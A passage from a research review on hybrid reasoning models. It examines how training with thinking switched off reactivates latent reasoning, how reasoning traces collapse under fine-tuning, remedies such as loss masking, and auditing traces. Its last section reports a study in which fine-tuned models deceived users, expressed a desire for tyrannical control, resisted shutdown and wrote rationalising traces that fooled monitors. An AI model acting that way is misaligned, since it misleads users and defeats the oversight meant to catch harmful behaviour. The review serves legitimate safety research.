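| 4 | 61.1% | 24,700 | 59% | 54% | 1.42 |
| 5 | 41.7% | 28,400 | 34% | 41% | 1.55 |

Accuracy peaked at 72%, just below the 74% that the original model scores in thinking mode. A checkpoint saved after only 15 steps scored 19%, hardly better than the original model in non-thinking mode, but multiplying its update by seven raised the score to 68%. Fifteen steps are unlikely to have taught the model enough mathematics to explain that gain, so they more plausibly began to turn on an ability it already had.

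The enlarged updates also made the model write the closing thinking marker, although the template had already closed the block and the reward did not favor writing another. The stray marker appeared exactly once in each of 443 responses, at a median position 91% of the way through, compared with 92% in real thinking mode. A clean solution usually followed it. The original model never wrote the marker in 1,260 non-thinking responses.

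The marker doesn't appear at $c = 1$. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* also found no stray markers after GRPO with thinking off, but it found them in up to 70% of non-thinking responses from models trained to imitate a thinking teacher. A stray marker is therefore a sign of strong leakage, but its absence doesn't rule out leakage.

The claim that the enlarged model never exceeds thinking mode is less certain. With two responses to each of 90 problems, the gap between 72% and 74% has a standard error of up to 3.7 points, so the enlarged model could be several points better or worse. At $c = 3$, 18% of its responses ran out of tokens, while only about 7% of the original model's thinking-mode responses failed to close their trace, so the enlarged model might have scored above 74% with a higher token limit. The researchers also chose the factors on the same 90 problems and did not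 enlarge an unrelated update as a control.

### Exchanging part of the activations

The second intervention tests how much the trained model's gain depends on the activations that separate the two modes. Using only the original model and 128 training problems, Zhu and colleagues found eight directions at each layer that capture this separation and together form the thinking subspace. One direction is the average difference between the modes on the same text, and the other seven cover most of the remaining variation in that difference.

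The trained model then answered the AIME problems while the original model read the same tokens alongside it. After every layer except the last, the researchers overwrote the trained model's activations within the subspace with the original model's. With $Q$ for a matrix whose columns are the eight directions, the replacement is

$$h_{\text{trained}} \leftarrow h_{\text{trained}} + Q Q^{\mathsf T}\,(h_{\text{original}} - h_{\text{trained}}).$$

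Each activation vector has 4,096 numbers, and the exchange changes it only along the eight directions. The researchers also ran the exchange in reverse, with the original model writing the answers using the trained model's values in the subspace.

The results were compared with those from two control subspaces of the same size. One spans the directions in which ordinary non-thinking activations vary most, found by principal component analysis (PCA), and the other spans random directions.

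| Activations exchanged | Gain removed from the trained model | Gain transferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking subspace | 75% | 50% |
| PCA subspace | 22% | 25% |
| Random subspace | −3% | 10% |
| Average difference only (one direction) | 22% | – |

In this experiment, the original model scored 18.9% and the trained one 41.1%. Replacing the trained model's values in the thinking subspace with the original model's lowered its score to 24.4% and shortened its answers from 7,000 to 4,200 tokens. With the same replacement in the PCA subspace, it scored 36.1%.

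The researchers chose to compare the thinking and PCA subspaces before they saw any AIME results. The 12-point difference is at least 2.4 times its standard error, so the thinking subspace almost certainly matters more. The 75% estimate for the share removed is much less precise. If we treat the answers as independent, its 95% interval runs from about 40% to more than 100%.

The exchange shows how much of the gain depends on the shift toward thinking, but it doesn't show that 75% of the gain comes from ability the model had before training. Suppose training had both made long reasoning available in non-thinking mode and improved it. Removing the shift would then take away the benefit of both changes, because the answers would be too short to use the improved reasoning.

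A simpler experiment in the appendix avoids this problem because it uses only the original model. The researchers took the difference between the model's average activations in the two modes and added it to layer 18 while the model answered without thinking. At full strength, this raised accuracy from 19% to 60%, well above the trained model's 43%. The original model therefore already had the ability to exceed the trained model's score.

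At half strength, however, the steered model used about as many reflection words as the trained model but scored 29%. With only one response per problem in this run, the 14-point gap is only a little over twice its standard error. The gap suggests that reflection was more useful in the trained model than in a model steered toward thinking by a fixed vector, which is consistent with the similar comparison by Liu and Honavar.

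### The heads that read the empty block

The thinking and non-thinking prompts differ only in the four tokens of the empty block. Those tokens can influence the answer only through attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Of the 8B model's 1,152 heads, 91% place less than 1% of their attention on the block, and only seven place 10% or more.

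Zhu and colleagues blocked attention to the empty block in selected heads of the original model. They measured the activation shift, and also how far the model's next-token predictions moved toward those of thinking mode:

$$R = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{think}} \,\Vert\, p_{\text{blocked}})}{\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{think}} \,\Vert\, p_{\text{non-think}})}.$$

KL divergence measures how much two sets of predictions differ. $R$ is 0% if blocking changes nothing and 100% if the predictions match thinking mode exactly.

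| Heads blocked | 8B: α | 8B: R | 4B: α | 4B: R | 1.7B: α | 1.7B: R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.11 | 89% | 1.17 | 85% | 1.13 | 90% |
| The 5% that attend most to the block | 0.78 | 72% | 0.88 | 74% | 0.66 | 77% |
| A random 5% | 0.03 | 3% | 0.04 | 6% | 0.02 | 3% |

Blocking the 5% of heads that attend most to the empty block, 58 heads in the 8B model, moved the model most of the way to thinking mode. Reinforcement learning works through some of the same heads. When the researchers copied the outputs of individual heads from the trained 8B model into the original, one at a time, a head in layer 18 reproduced 44% of the activation shift. That head ranks second in attention to the block. At every model size, the three heads with the largest effects were among the 5% that attend most to the block, compared with 0.1 expected by chance. Training seems to make the empty block less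 effective at turning thinking off.

We can conclude less about accuracy from this experiment than from the other two. The models processed the first 2,048 tokens of recorded answers and generated nothing, so we don't know whether blocking the heads would make a model reason longer or solve more problems. The measure $R$ also leaves out the first token of the answer, which the blocking can't affect. The two modes differ by 17 to 20 nats (the unit of KL divergence) at that token, compared with 0.02 to 0.03 nats at each later token.

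### Why a correctness reward favours text that resembles thinking

The reward in this training is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, regardless of style. To find out why the model moved toward thinking anyway, Zhu and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each of 256 training questions from the original 8B model and divided them into groups of five, as in training.

If one of five rollouts is correct, the mean reward is $(1-4)/5 = -0.6$. The correct rollout is 1.6 above the mean, and each wrong one is 0.4 below it. The standard deviation is

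$$\sqrt{\frac{1.6^2 + 4 \times 0.4^2}{4}} = \sqrt{0.8} \approx 0.89,$$

so the correct rollout has an advantage of $1.6/0.89 = +1.79$ and each wrong one has $-0.4/0.89 = -0.45$. If four are correct, the mean is +0.6. Each correct rollout then has an advantage of only +0.45, and the wrong one has −1.79. (The training software divides the squared deviations by four, one less than the group size. Dividing by five would make every advantage about 12% larger.)

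The next table adds the think win rates. These compare each answer with all the sampled answers, so 50% is typical.

| Correct rollouts out of five | Advantage, correct | Advantage, wrong | Win rate, correct | Win rate, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.79 | −0.45 | 57.8% | 51.9% |
| 2 | +1.10 | −0.73 | 54.3% | 52.2% |
| 3 | +0.73 | −1.10 | 46.8% | 45.2% |
| 4 | +0.45 | −1.79 | 40.5% | 38.0% |

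The correct answers with the largest advantages resemble thinking the most. They come from hard questions, which the model seldom solves, and the answers that do solve them tend to involve more reflection. Among wrong answers, those that most resemble thinking receive the smallest penalties.

The individual advantages make hard questions look more important than they are, though. Four correct rollouts at +0.45 each total 1.79, the same as a single correct rollout at +1.79. Training compares correct and wrong answers to the same question, and the positive and negative advantages within each group cancel out, so the model moves toward the correct answers and away from the wrong ones by equal amounts.

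Correct answers resemble thinking more than incorrect ones do in every row, by 5.9, 2.1, 1.6 and 2.5 points. Multiplying each gap by the group's total positive advantage gives a rough measure of how strongly the group favours thinking. By this measure, a group with one correct answer favours thinking more than twice as strongly as any other group.

These gaps are small, but they recur in every batch. The researchers computed a single training update from these answers, and it raised $\alpha$ by 0.0075. When they shuffled the advantages within each group, $\alpha$ fell by 0.0022, and when they reinforced every answer equally, it rose by only 0.0006. The 8B run made 268 updates, four per step. If each had raised $\alpha$ by 0.0075, the total increase would have been about 2, far more than the observed 0.56. Even a weak preference for thinking in each update is enough to explain the shift.

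### Does reactivation rule out new ability?

Zhu and colleagues present good evidence that leakage contributes to the gain, but their accuracy results rest on one or two responses per problem in most conditions. They enlarged the update and exchanged activations only in the 8B model, and all their models come from the Qwen3 family. It is also hard to draw general conclusions about reinforcement learning from Qwen models, because earlier work that Zhu and colleagues cite found that even random rewards produced most of the usual gain on them.

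Liu and Honavar ran a similar study independently, with 16 responses to each of 120 competition problems. They included MiniCPM4.1-8B, a hybrid model from outside the Qwen family, as well as other kinds of training. They measured how far each trained model had moved along a thinking direction and subtracted that movement at layer 20 as the model wrote. The share of the gain that disappears is what they call the leakage ratio:

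$$\lambda = \frac{\text{accuracy after training} - \text{accuracy with the shift removed}}{\text{accuracy after training} - \text{accuracy before training}}.$$

The table gives non-thinking accuracy for the best checkpoint of each run.

| Model | Training | Before | After | Shift removed | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 17.8% | 47.2% | 34.9% | 42% |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 16.0% | 44.5% | 31.2% | 47% |
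| MiniCPM4.1-8B | GRPO | 18.0% | 43.6% | 30.4% | 52% |
| Qwen3-8B | Supervised | 17.8% | 41.7% | 26.7% | 63% |
| Qwen3-4B | Supervised | 16.0% | 40.8% | 26.1% | 59% |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-distillation | 17.8% | 33.1% | 21.0% | 79% |

In all three GRPO models, accuracy changed by less than two points when the trained model's movement was subtracted along a random direction instead. Leakage is therefore not limited to Qwen or to one kind of training. The larger samples also make these estimates much more precise.

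About half of the GRPO gain remained after the subtraction, but we can't count that half as new ability. Liu and Honavar point out that a single direction at one layer may miss some of the leakage. On the other hand, the intervention made the models repeat themselves more, so some of the lost accuracy may be damage from the intervention itself. Among answers that ended normally, 91% of the loss remained, so damage explains only a small part of it. I take the ratio as evidence that leakage is a large part of the gain, but I wouldn't rely on the exact share.

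Two other results from this study support reactivation. Pushing the GRPO-trained Qwen3-8B further along the thinking direction raised its accuracy from 47.2% to 55.3%, close to the original model's 55.7% in thinking mode, though an even stronger push lowered it to 53.7%. The gains also tended to be largest on the problems where turning on thinking had most helped the original model, with a rank correlation of 0.84. Any improvement would produce some correlation, because very easy and impossible problems leave no room for gains.

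Whether the rest counts as "new" also depends on the definition. A model can score higher by more reliably solving problems it used to solve only occasionally, or by reaching the same answers with less text. Liu and Honavar limited training responses to 8,192 tokens, which could have taught the model to reason more concisely. They suggest comparing the trained model with the original thinking mode at several token budgets, which would distinguish more efficient reasoning from the ability to solve problems that were previously out of reach.

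Other work suggests that the kind of training matters. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) compares nine thinking models with their base models. In its hybrid system, the base model writes while signals from the thinking model steer it toward particular kinds of reasoning. Steering couldn't fully reproduce the models trained on another model's traces, and those models appear to have learned or refined their reasoning during that training. GRPO trains a model on its own rollouts, so we should expect it to rely more on what the model can already do.

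### Reactivation and the gains in thinking mode

Zhu and colleagues don't report thinking-mode accuracy after training, in the main text or the appendices. The 74% they give is for the original model. Their study therefore shows what happened to the fast mode but doesn't show whether the slow mode improved.

The thinking-mode gains that Xu and colleagues report need a separate explanation. Reactivation can raise non-thinking accuracy because the empty block had been suppressing an ability the model already had. With thinking on, the prompt contains no empty block and the model was already reasoning at length, so there is much less to reactivate.

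The next table compares both modes before and after the model was trained by reinforcement learning with thinking off. Xu and colleagues' figures are averages over their three mathematics benchmarks.

| Source | Model | Non-thinking mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 17% → 43% | 74% → not reported |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 19.4% → 61.4% | 61.8% → 65.7% |
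| *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* | Qwen3-8B | 19.3% → 23.7% | 63.1% → 64.3% |

Xu and colleagues' fast mode ended with almost exactly the score the slow mode had before training, as we would expect from reactivation, but the slow mode also improved by four points. The two findings are compatible, because most of the fast mode's large gain could come from ability the model already had, while a smaller improvement in the reasoning itself raised the slow mode's score.

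Thinking mode seems to have improved because the model reasons better or uses the same reasoning more reliably. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the improvement, because the model's AIME 2024 responses shortened from 18,000 to 15,100 tokens. Finishing more responses doesn't seem to explain it either, because raising the limit beyond 48K tokens on AIME 2025 hardly helped the original model, yet the trained model scored 2.3 points higher. Average scores can't distinguish better reasoning from more reliable use of the same reasoning, but comparing pass@k in thinking mode before and after training would help show whether the model can solve problems it never solved before.

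The third row of the table is a weaker test. The 1.2-point gain in thinking mode, averaged over four training runs, is within the sampling error, and the researchers chose the best checkpoint for each mode. The fast mode improved by only four points, so this training produced much less of the effect that Zhu and colleagues studied.

In the same paper, supervised fine-tuning raised non-thinking accuracy from 19.3% to 50.0% but left thinking-mode accuracy almost unchanged (63.1% before, 63.0% after). A large non-thinking gain is therefore no evidence that a model reasons better, and developers can find out only by testing it with thinking on.

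Liu and Honavar found a similar asymmetry inside Qwen3-8B. After 500 steps of GRPO, the average non-thinking activations had moved by 66% of the original distance between the modes, and the thinking activations by 10%, so most of the change was in how the model responds to the empty block. The smaller movement in thinking mode is consistent with either a modest gain, like the one Xu and colleagues measured, or a modest loss, because the distance doesn't indicate whether the reasoning improved.

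## Fine-tuning on answers that contain no reasoning

Companies that adapt an open model to their own work usually have questions and finished answers, but no record of the reasoning that connects them. Supervised fine-tuning on such data can make a reasoning model stop reasoning even when thinking is switched on. Reinforcement learning with thinking switched off had a milder effect. Zhu and colleagues found that it moved the boundary between the thinking and non-thinking modes, and Xu and colleagues found in separate experiments that it mostly left long reasoning intact.

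Much of the difference comes from where the empty think block is placed. In both groups' reinforcement learning, the block was part of the prompt, so the models never learned to write one. In ordinary fine-tuning, the prompt often ends exactly where a thinking-mode prompt ends, and the empty block is the start of the response. Training then teaches the model to write an empty block in thinking mode. If the model at first gives the block a probability of one in a thousand, the block adds $-\ln 0.001 \approx 6.9$ to the loss of every example. The model learns the block quickly because, unlike the answers, it is the same in every example. The models in Fusion Bench kept reasoning after thousands of non-thinking examples, but they had also trained on reasoning traces.

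### Measuring the loss of traces

Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, fine-tuned four models on 2,674 chemistry questions whose answers contained a short explanation and a result, but no reasoning trace. The models were Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B from the Allen Institute for AI, Nvidia's Nemotron-7B, and Llama-R1-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's traces. The researchers trained each model twice with LoRA and tested it with thinking on, using 256 questions each from held-out chemistry, GSM8K and EvalPlus, a set of short programming tasks.

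They sorted the responses into four classes. A valid trace is complete, non-empty and separable from the answer. An empty trace has markers with nothing between them, a missing trace has no markers to find, and a truncated trace starts but never closes. Two measures follow:

$$\text{valid reasoning rate} = \frac{\text{responses with a valid trace}}{\text{all responses}}$$

$$\text{accuracy given valid reasoning} = \frac{\text{correct responses with a valid trace}}{\text{responses with a valid trace}}$$

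The first measure, the valid reasoning rate, checks only a trace's form, so a valid trace can still contain nonsense. Twist and colleagues call a progressive fall in this rate "reasoning-trace collapse". Typically, the second measure holds steady while the rate falls.

The next table gives the valid reasoning rate followed by overall accuracy, both in per cent, before and after training. The researchers tried two formats for the training answers, one starting with an empty think block and one with no thinking markers.

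| Model | Test | Before | Empty block | No markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Chemistry | 73.0 / 28.9 | 0.0 / 54.1 | 0.0 / 52.3 |
| | GSM8K | 98.4 / 95.3 | 60.2 / 79.5 | 96.3 / 96.3 |
| Nemotron-7B | Chemistry | 73.0 / 34.0 | 0.0 / 51.4 | 0.0 / 53.5 |
| | GSM8K | 100 / 94.5 | 99.8 / 93.0 | 99.4 / 92.4 |
| Llama-R1-8B | Chemistry | 57.4 / 32.4 | 70.9 / 43.2 | 0.2 / 54.5 |
| | GSM8K | 93.8 / 85.9 | 100 / 70.1 | 58.6 / 69.9 |
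| Olmo-3-7B | Chemistry | 83.6 / 23.8 | 61.5 / 22.9 | 59.2 / 19.9 |
| | GSM8K | 99.6 / 96.5 | 79.7 / 74.8 | 44.9 / 41.4 |

On chemistry, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B stopped writing traces while their accuracy rose to between 51% and 54%. A developer who checked only accuracy would have called the training a success. In both runs with the empty block, Qwen3-8B's valid reasoning rate fell to about 10% after 400 of the 2,000 training steps and to zero by step 700.

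Part of the gain in accuracy came from the model finishing more of its responses. Before training, 27% of Qwen3-8B's chemistry responses never closed their reasoning trace, and all of those counted as wrong. Of the responses it finished, 39.6% were correct. If it had finished the rest with the same accuracy, it would have gained about 11 of the 25 points without getting better at chemistry.

The loss was much smaller in programming, where Qwen3-8B still wrote valid traces for 92% of EvalPlus problems, compared with 94% before fine-tuning. When the researchers trained it on code instead, the traces disappeared most clearly on EvalPlus. The model seems to learn to skip reasoning mainly on the kind of question it trained on, so a developer who tests only on standard mathematics problems could miss the collapse. Lower learning rates delayed the collapse, but the model also learned chemistry more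 slowly. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, lost its chemistry traces too.

Bhalerao, Chang and colleagues (2026) also ran into this problem in *GRADE*, where they fine-tuned Qwen3-14B to judge whether a tutor had noticed a student's mistake, using the labels "yes", "no" and "to some extent". They scored it by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each label and gives every label equal weight. The fine-tuned model scored 0.72 with thinking off and 0.22 with thinking on. With thinking on, its traces were empty, and it wrote solutions to the student's mathematics problem instead of a label. Before fine-tuning, only 1–2% of the model's thinking-mode outputs were unusable.

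Adding 1,000 synthetic examples to the training data brought the thinking-mode score back to 0.72. Bhalerao and colleagues report label scores for this experiment but not how many traces were valid, so the model may have recovered the format without the reasoning.

### A lost habit or a lost ability

Qwen3-8B's results on GSM8K, after training with the empty block, help to tell the two apart. It wrote a valid trace for 60.2% of the problems and solved 98.4% of those, but its overall accuracy was only 79.5%. Its accuracy on the remaining problems must therefore have been

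$$\frac{79.5 - 0.602 \times 98.4}{0.398} \approx 51\%.$$

The 51% combines two very different kinds of response, so the model may not simply be reasoning as well as ever when it reasons and doing badly when it doesn't. Truncated traces leave no usable answer, and in the paper's other runs they always scored zero, so the 51% can be broken down further.

| Response | Share of responses | Accuracy | Points contributed |
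|---|---|---|---|
| Valid trace | 60.2% | 98.4% | 59.2 |
| Empty trace | 21.7% | about 93% | 20.3 |
| Truncated trace | 18.2% | 0% | 0 |

When the model skipped its trace, it still answered correctly about 93% of the time. Nearly all of the drop in accuracy, from 95.3% to 79.5%, came from traces it started but didn't finish. Twist and colleagues suggest that models like this one may be forgetting to reason before they answer. That description fits the empty traces, but skipping the trace reduced accuracy very little on these easy problems.

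The 98.4% could still be inflated if the model produced reasoning traces only for the easier problems. The set of problems it both reasoned about and solved was stable. Of the 152 problems in that set at one run's final checkpoint, about 147 had also been in it 400 steps earlier, compared with about 96 expected by chance. But the learning rate was close to zero by then, so the set would likely have been stable whether or not its problems were easier.

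Selection can't account for a large hidden loss on those problems, because the loss is at most 1.6 points even if the original model would have solved every one of them. GPT-5-mini also judged 100 traces from before training and 100 from after, step by step, and found 94% and 92% correct. Because of selection, these results don't show how well the model would have reasoned about the other 40% of problems.

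In another run on the same chemistry data, the researchers left the empty block out of the loss. Qwen3-8B then wrote valid traces for 99.8% of GSM8K problems and solved 96.5%. The chemistry answers themselves had not damaged its mathematical reasoning, so the model in the first run seems to have failed because it lost the habit of writing out its reasoning.

Llama-R1-8B, by contrast, still wrote a valid trace for every GSM8K problem after training with the empty block, but its accuracy fell from 85.9% to 70.1%. Its reasoning had become worse, or at least less successful, so a high valid reasoning rate doesn't show that the reasoning is undamaged.

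### An empty block or no markers

When an answer has no reasoning trace, a developer can leave out the markers that normally surround the trace or include them as an empty block. The better choice depends on the model. Leaving the markers out protected Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, while including an empty block protected Llama-R1-8B and Olmo-3-7B. The choice made no difference for Nemotron-7B. For the three models where it mattered, the default format was the worse one. Qwen3's template inserts an empty block when an answer has no trace, and the others leave the markers out.

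Olmo-3-7B's template may explain some of its failures. It places the opening marker in the prompt, so every response begins inside a trace. A model that has learned from marker-free examples to explain, answer and stop could do so without closing the trace. The researchers' figures are consistent with this. After training without markers, 55.1% of one run's GSM8K responses were counted as truncated, but only 0.4% had run out of tokens. The others stopped on their own. Some of those may have contained the correct answer but would still have been marked wrong.

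On chemistry, almost all of Olmo's truncated responses did hit the limit of about 32,000 tokens. A truncation rate can therefore include two opposite faults, stopping too soon and failing to stop, and a larger token budget could help only with the second.

### Ways to keep the traces

The cheapest remedy is to exclude the empty reasoning block from the loss. Twist and colleagues also tried excluding the question, so that the model learns only from the answer. As a more expensive alternative, they gave GPT-5-mini the question and correct answer for each example and had it write a short reasoning trace. It produced usable traces for 90% of the examples.

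The table again gives the valid reasoning rate and overall accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Test | Empty block masked | Answer only | Teacher-written traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Chemistry | 81.4 / 42.8 | 83.0 / 45.1 | 99.2 / 50.8 |
| | GSM8K | 99.8 / 96.5 | 99.6 / 96.5 | 99.6 / 96.7 |
| Nemotron-7B | Chemistry | 75.4 / 44.3 | 82.0 / 50.0 | 97.9 / 44.7 |
| | GSM8K | 100 / 94.7 | 100 / 92.6 | 100 / 92.8 |
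| Llama-R1-8B | Chemistry | 61.7 / 41.8 | 53.7 / 38.9 | 98.2 / 55.3 |
| | GSM8K | 100 / 71.7 | 99.0 / 77.5 | 100 / 68.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Chemistry | 61.9 / 20.7 | 71.3 / 31.8 | 23.6 / 10.9 |
| | GSM8K | 69.3 / 64.8 | 52.5 / 49.8 | 21.9 / 21.1 |

For Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, masking a few tokens per example raised the valid reasoning rate on chemistry from zero to more than 75%. The benefit is doubtful for Llama-R1-8B and Olmo-3-7B. Masking did better than their default format, but training with the unmasked empty block kept all of Llama-R1-8B's GSM8K traces and more of Olmo-3-7B's than either kind of masking did.

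Masking also lowered Qwen3-8B's chemistry score, from 54.1% without masking to 42.8% with the block masked. Most of that gap comes from traces that never finished, because the responses with a valid trace were 52.5% correct, up from 39.6% before training. So practice at answering chemistry questions after an empty block seems to have improved the answers the model gave after a full trace. Training without traces helped the thinking mode once the model was no longer learning to skip it, as in Xu and colleagues' reinforcement learning.

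Teacher-written traces worked best for preserving the form of the reasoning in three models but failed badly in Olmo-3-7B. In the run the researchers examined, 79% of Olmo's GSM8K responses ended without closing the reasoning trace, though none of them had reached the token limit. Missing closing markers in the training data can't explain this, because the teacher's traces included them. Twist and colleagues suspect an interaction with the reinforcement learning in Olmo's original training but didn't test this.

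Masking was already standard advice for Qwen3. SWIFT's *Qwen3 Best Practices*, a guide to a fine-tuning toolkit, recommends leaving the empty block out of the loss when the data has no traces. Qwen's *ms swift* gives a second option, adding the command that turns off Qwen3's thinking to every question. The model then learns to write an empty block when the user asks for one, which it could already do. This should leave the model's default behavior unchanged, though the chemistry experiments didn't test it.

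Masking can also help when the data contains reasoning traces. *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to call tools, using examples that included reasoning. When it was trained on the full examples, including the traces, the model answered a smaller share of questions than the untrained thinking model. With the traces masked, it answered 86%, the highest share of any model in the comparison.

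A more elaborate remedy lets the model write its own reasoning traces. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher's prompt contains the question, the example answer and an instruction to respond in its own way, including the thinking. The student sees only the question and writes a response. Training moves the student's next-token probabilities toward the teacher's. Because the teacher is the same model, it reasons in the style the student already has.

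They tried this with Olmo-3-7B-Think on medical questions whose answers had no traces.

| | Accuracy | Mean length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.2% | 4,612 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 23.5% | 3,273 |
| Self-distillation | 43.7% | 4,180 |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the model worse at the task it was trained on. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to a collapse in the depth of its reasoning, which they measure only by length. Unclosed traces, Olmo's main problem in the chemistry experiments, would also lower both accuracy and length. Self-distillation avoided the damage but took about four times as long to train. It was tested here only on the task it was trained for, so we don't know whether it would also have preserved Olmo's traces on GSM8K, where every other remedy fell short. It requires a model that can learn from an example in its prompt, and with a 3B model it did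 worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

### Training only the token that ends thinking

Choosing which tokens count toward the loss can also fix the opposite problem, a trace that never ends. The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of hybrid models from Nous Research. The 14B model had trained on traces of up to 16,000 tokens, but on LiveCodeBench 60% of its responses reached the 40,960-token limit before the trace ended.

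To fix this, they let the model generate traces, inserted the closing marker at 30,000 tokens, and had the model write an answer from there. They then fine-tuned it on these examples, computing the loss only on the closing marker and, as a side effect of their software, the token that ends the response. The tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning served only as context, so the model learned when to stop without learning to imitate its overlong traces. They also mixed in ordinary training examples with the usual loss.

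An earlier trial with a 20,000-token budget shows how much the masking mattered. It compared training on all response tokens, training on the closing marker only, and a control in which ordinary examples replaced the cut-off ones. Each cell gives accuracy, with the share of unfinished traces in brackets.

| | Before | 20K, all tokens | 20K, marker only | Control | 30K, marker only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
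| AIME 2024 | 55.0% (28.2%) | 51.3% (34.0%) | 35.4% (0.6%) | 56.5% (15.1%) | 55.4% (0.1%) |
| AIME 2025 | 48.7% (25.9%) | 41.7% (34.9%) | 27.3% (0.4%) | 44.0% (17.6%) | 46.8% (0.1%) |
| GPQA Diamond | 57.4% (18.2%) | 44.3% (49.6%) | 55.7% (0.4%) | 52.6% (30.0%) | 60.2% (0.2%) |
| LiveCodeBench | 28.6% (60.0%) | 33.6% (39.7%) | 41.8% (0.5%) | 46.0% (24.2%) | 42.5% (0.1%) |

Training on all the tokens made unfinished traces more common on three of the four benchmarks, even though every example included the end of a trace. The examples came from overlong responses, many of them repetitive, and the model apparently learned the repetition along with the ending. Training on only the marker almost eliminated unfinished traces.

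At 20,000 tokens, however, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by 20 points, presumably because many of the harder solutions needed more tokens. At 30,000, it was unchanged. The new stopping rule probably explains little of the large gain on LiveCodeBench, since the control run gained even more without any cut-off examples. Teknium and colleagues suspect that the second stage of training happened to correct a bug in the first.

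### Training on decisions, and auditing the trace

Some developers want reasoning traces mainly so that people can check why a model did something. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) studied an assistant that follows a group conversation and must decide at each point whether to speak or stay silent. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the decision alone, given as a single token, and tested it on 400 decision points with thinking mode on and off.

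| Qwen3-8B | Mode | Macro-F1 | Spoke when it should have stayed silent | Stayed silent when it should have spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Non-thinking | 0.096 | 98.9% | 2.6% |
| Untrained | Thinking | 0.536 | 23.2% | 57.9% |
| Trained on decisions | Non-thinking | 0.620 | 27.6% | 7.9% |
| Trained on decisions | Thinking | 0.367 | 62.4% | 23.7% |

Training took the non-thinking mode from useless to the highest score of the four, while the thinking mode's score dropped by almost a third. The published error rates imply that only 38 of the 400 moments called for speaking, so an assistant that never spoke would score about 0.475, which is higher than the trained model's score in thinking mode.

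The nature of the damage is less clear than its size. One way to measure judgement separately from how often the model speaks is to subtract the rate of speaking at the wrong moments from the rate at the right ones. For the thinking mode, this difference was 19 points before training and 14 after, a change well within noise for 38 moments. Training seems mainly to have made the thinking mode speak far too often. The same difference reached 65 points in the non-thinking mode, but the thinking mode shared none of that improvement.

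The drop also didn't recur in a larger model. After the same kind of training, Qwen3-30B's score with thinking rose from 0.494 to 0.562, while its score without thinking was 0.713. These figures come from only 200 moments.

Masking preserved the traces here as well. Mendi and Bent trained the model on its own traces and computed the loss only on the decision that followed. The model still reasoned in about 99% of cases, but its decisions were no better than in thinking mode before this training. Mendi and Bent had used only traces that led to a correct decision, to avoid teaching the model to justify answers after the fact, so the model practised on cases it could already handle.

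Auditors can be misled if they use a model's thinking mode to explain what it did in non-thinking mode. Mendi and Bent trained simple classifiers to predict the model's decision from its internal activations. For the trained non-thinking mode, the classifiers scored 0.997 before the model had written anything, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the untrained thinking mode, they scored 0.66 before the trace, hardly better than predicting from the conversation's text, and 0.98 after it. The two modes reach decisions in different ways and often make different ones, so a trace obtained by switching thinking on explains the thinking mode's decision rather than the deployed assistant's.

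Even within thinking mode, the common test of cutting the trace short can overstate how much the trace matters. Cutting it short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more, so much of the effect came from disturbing the format. When Mendi and Bent allowed for that, the content of the reasoning still influenced the decision, but only modestly.

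### Bad behaviour learned without thinking

A model can also keep producing reasoning traces but carry over harmful behaviour it learned with thinking switched off. In *Thought Crime* (2025), Chua and colleagues switched thinking off and fine-tuned reasoning models on examples of harmful behaviour, such as bad medical, legal and security advice, that contained no reasoning traces. When they switched thinking back on and asked about other things, the models gave deceptive answers, expressed a desire for tyrannical control and resisted being shut down.

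Some of the new traces openly planned to deceive the user. Others made the harmful answer sound reasonable, for example by arguing that taking several sleeping pills at once is safe. Monitors that read the traces often missed the misbehaviour because of such rationalisations.

What the models had learned in the fast mode thus persisted when they reasoned at length. Their traces were also complete and readable, so the valid reasoning rate would not reveal the problem. A developer who fine-tunes with thinking off has to test the model's behaviour with thinking on, as well as check that it still produces traces.
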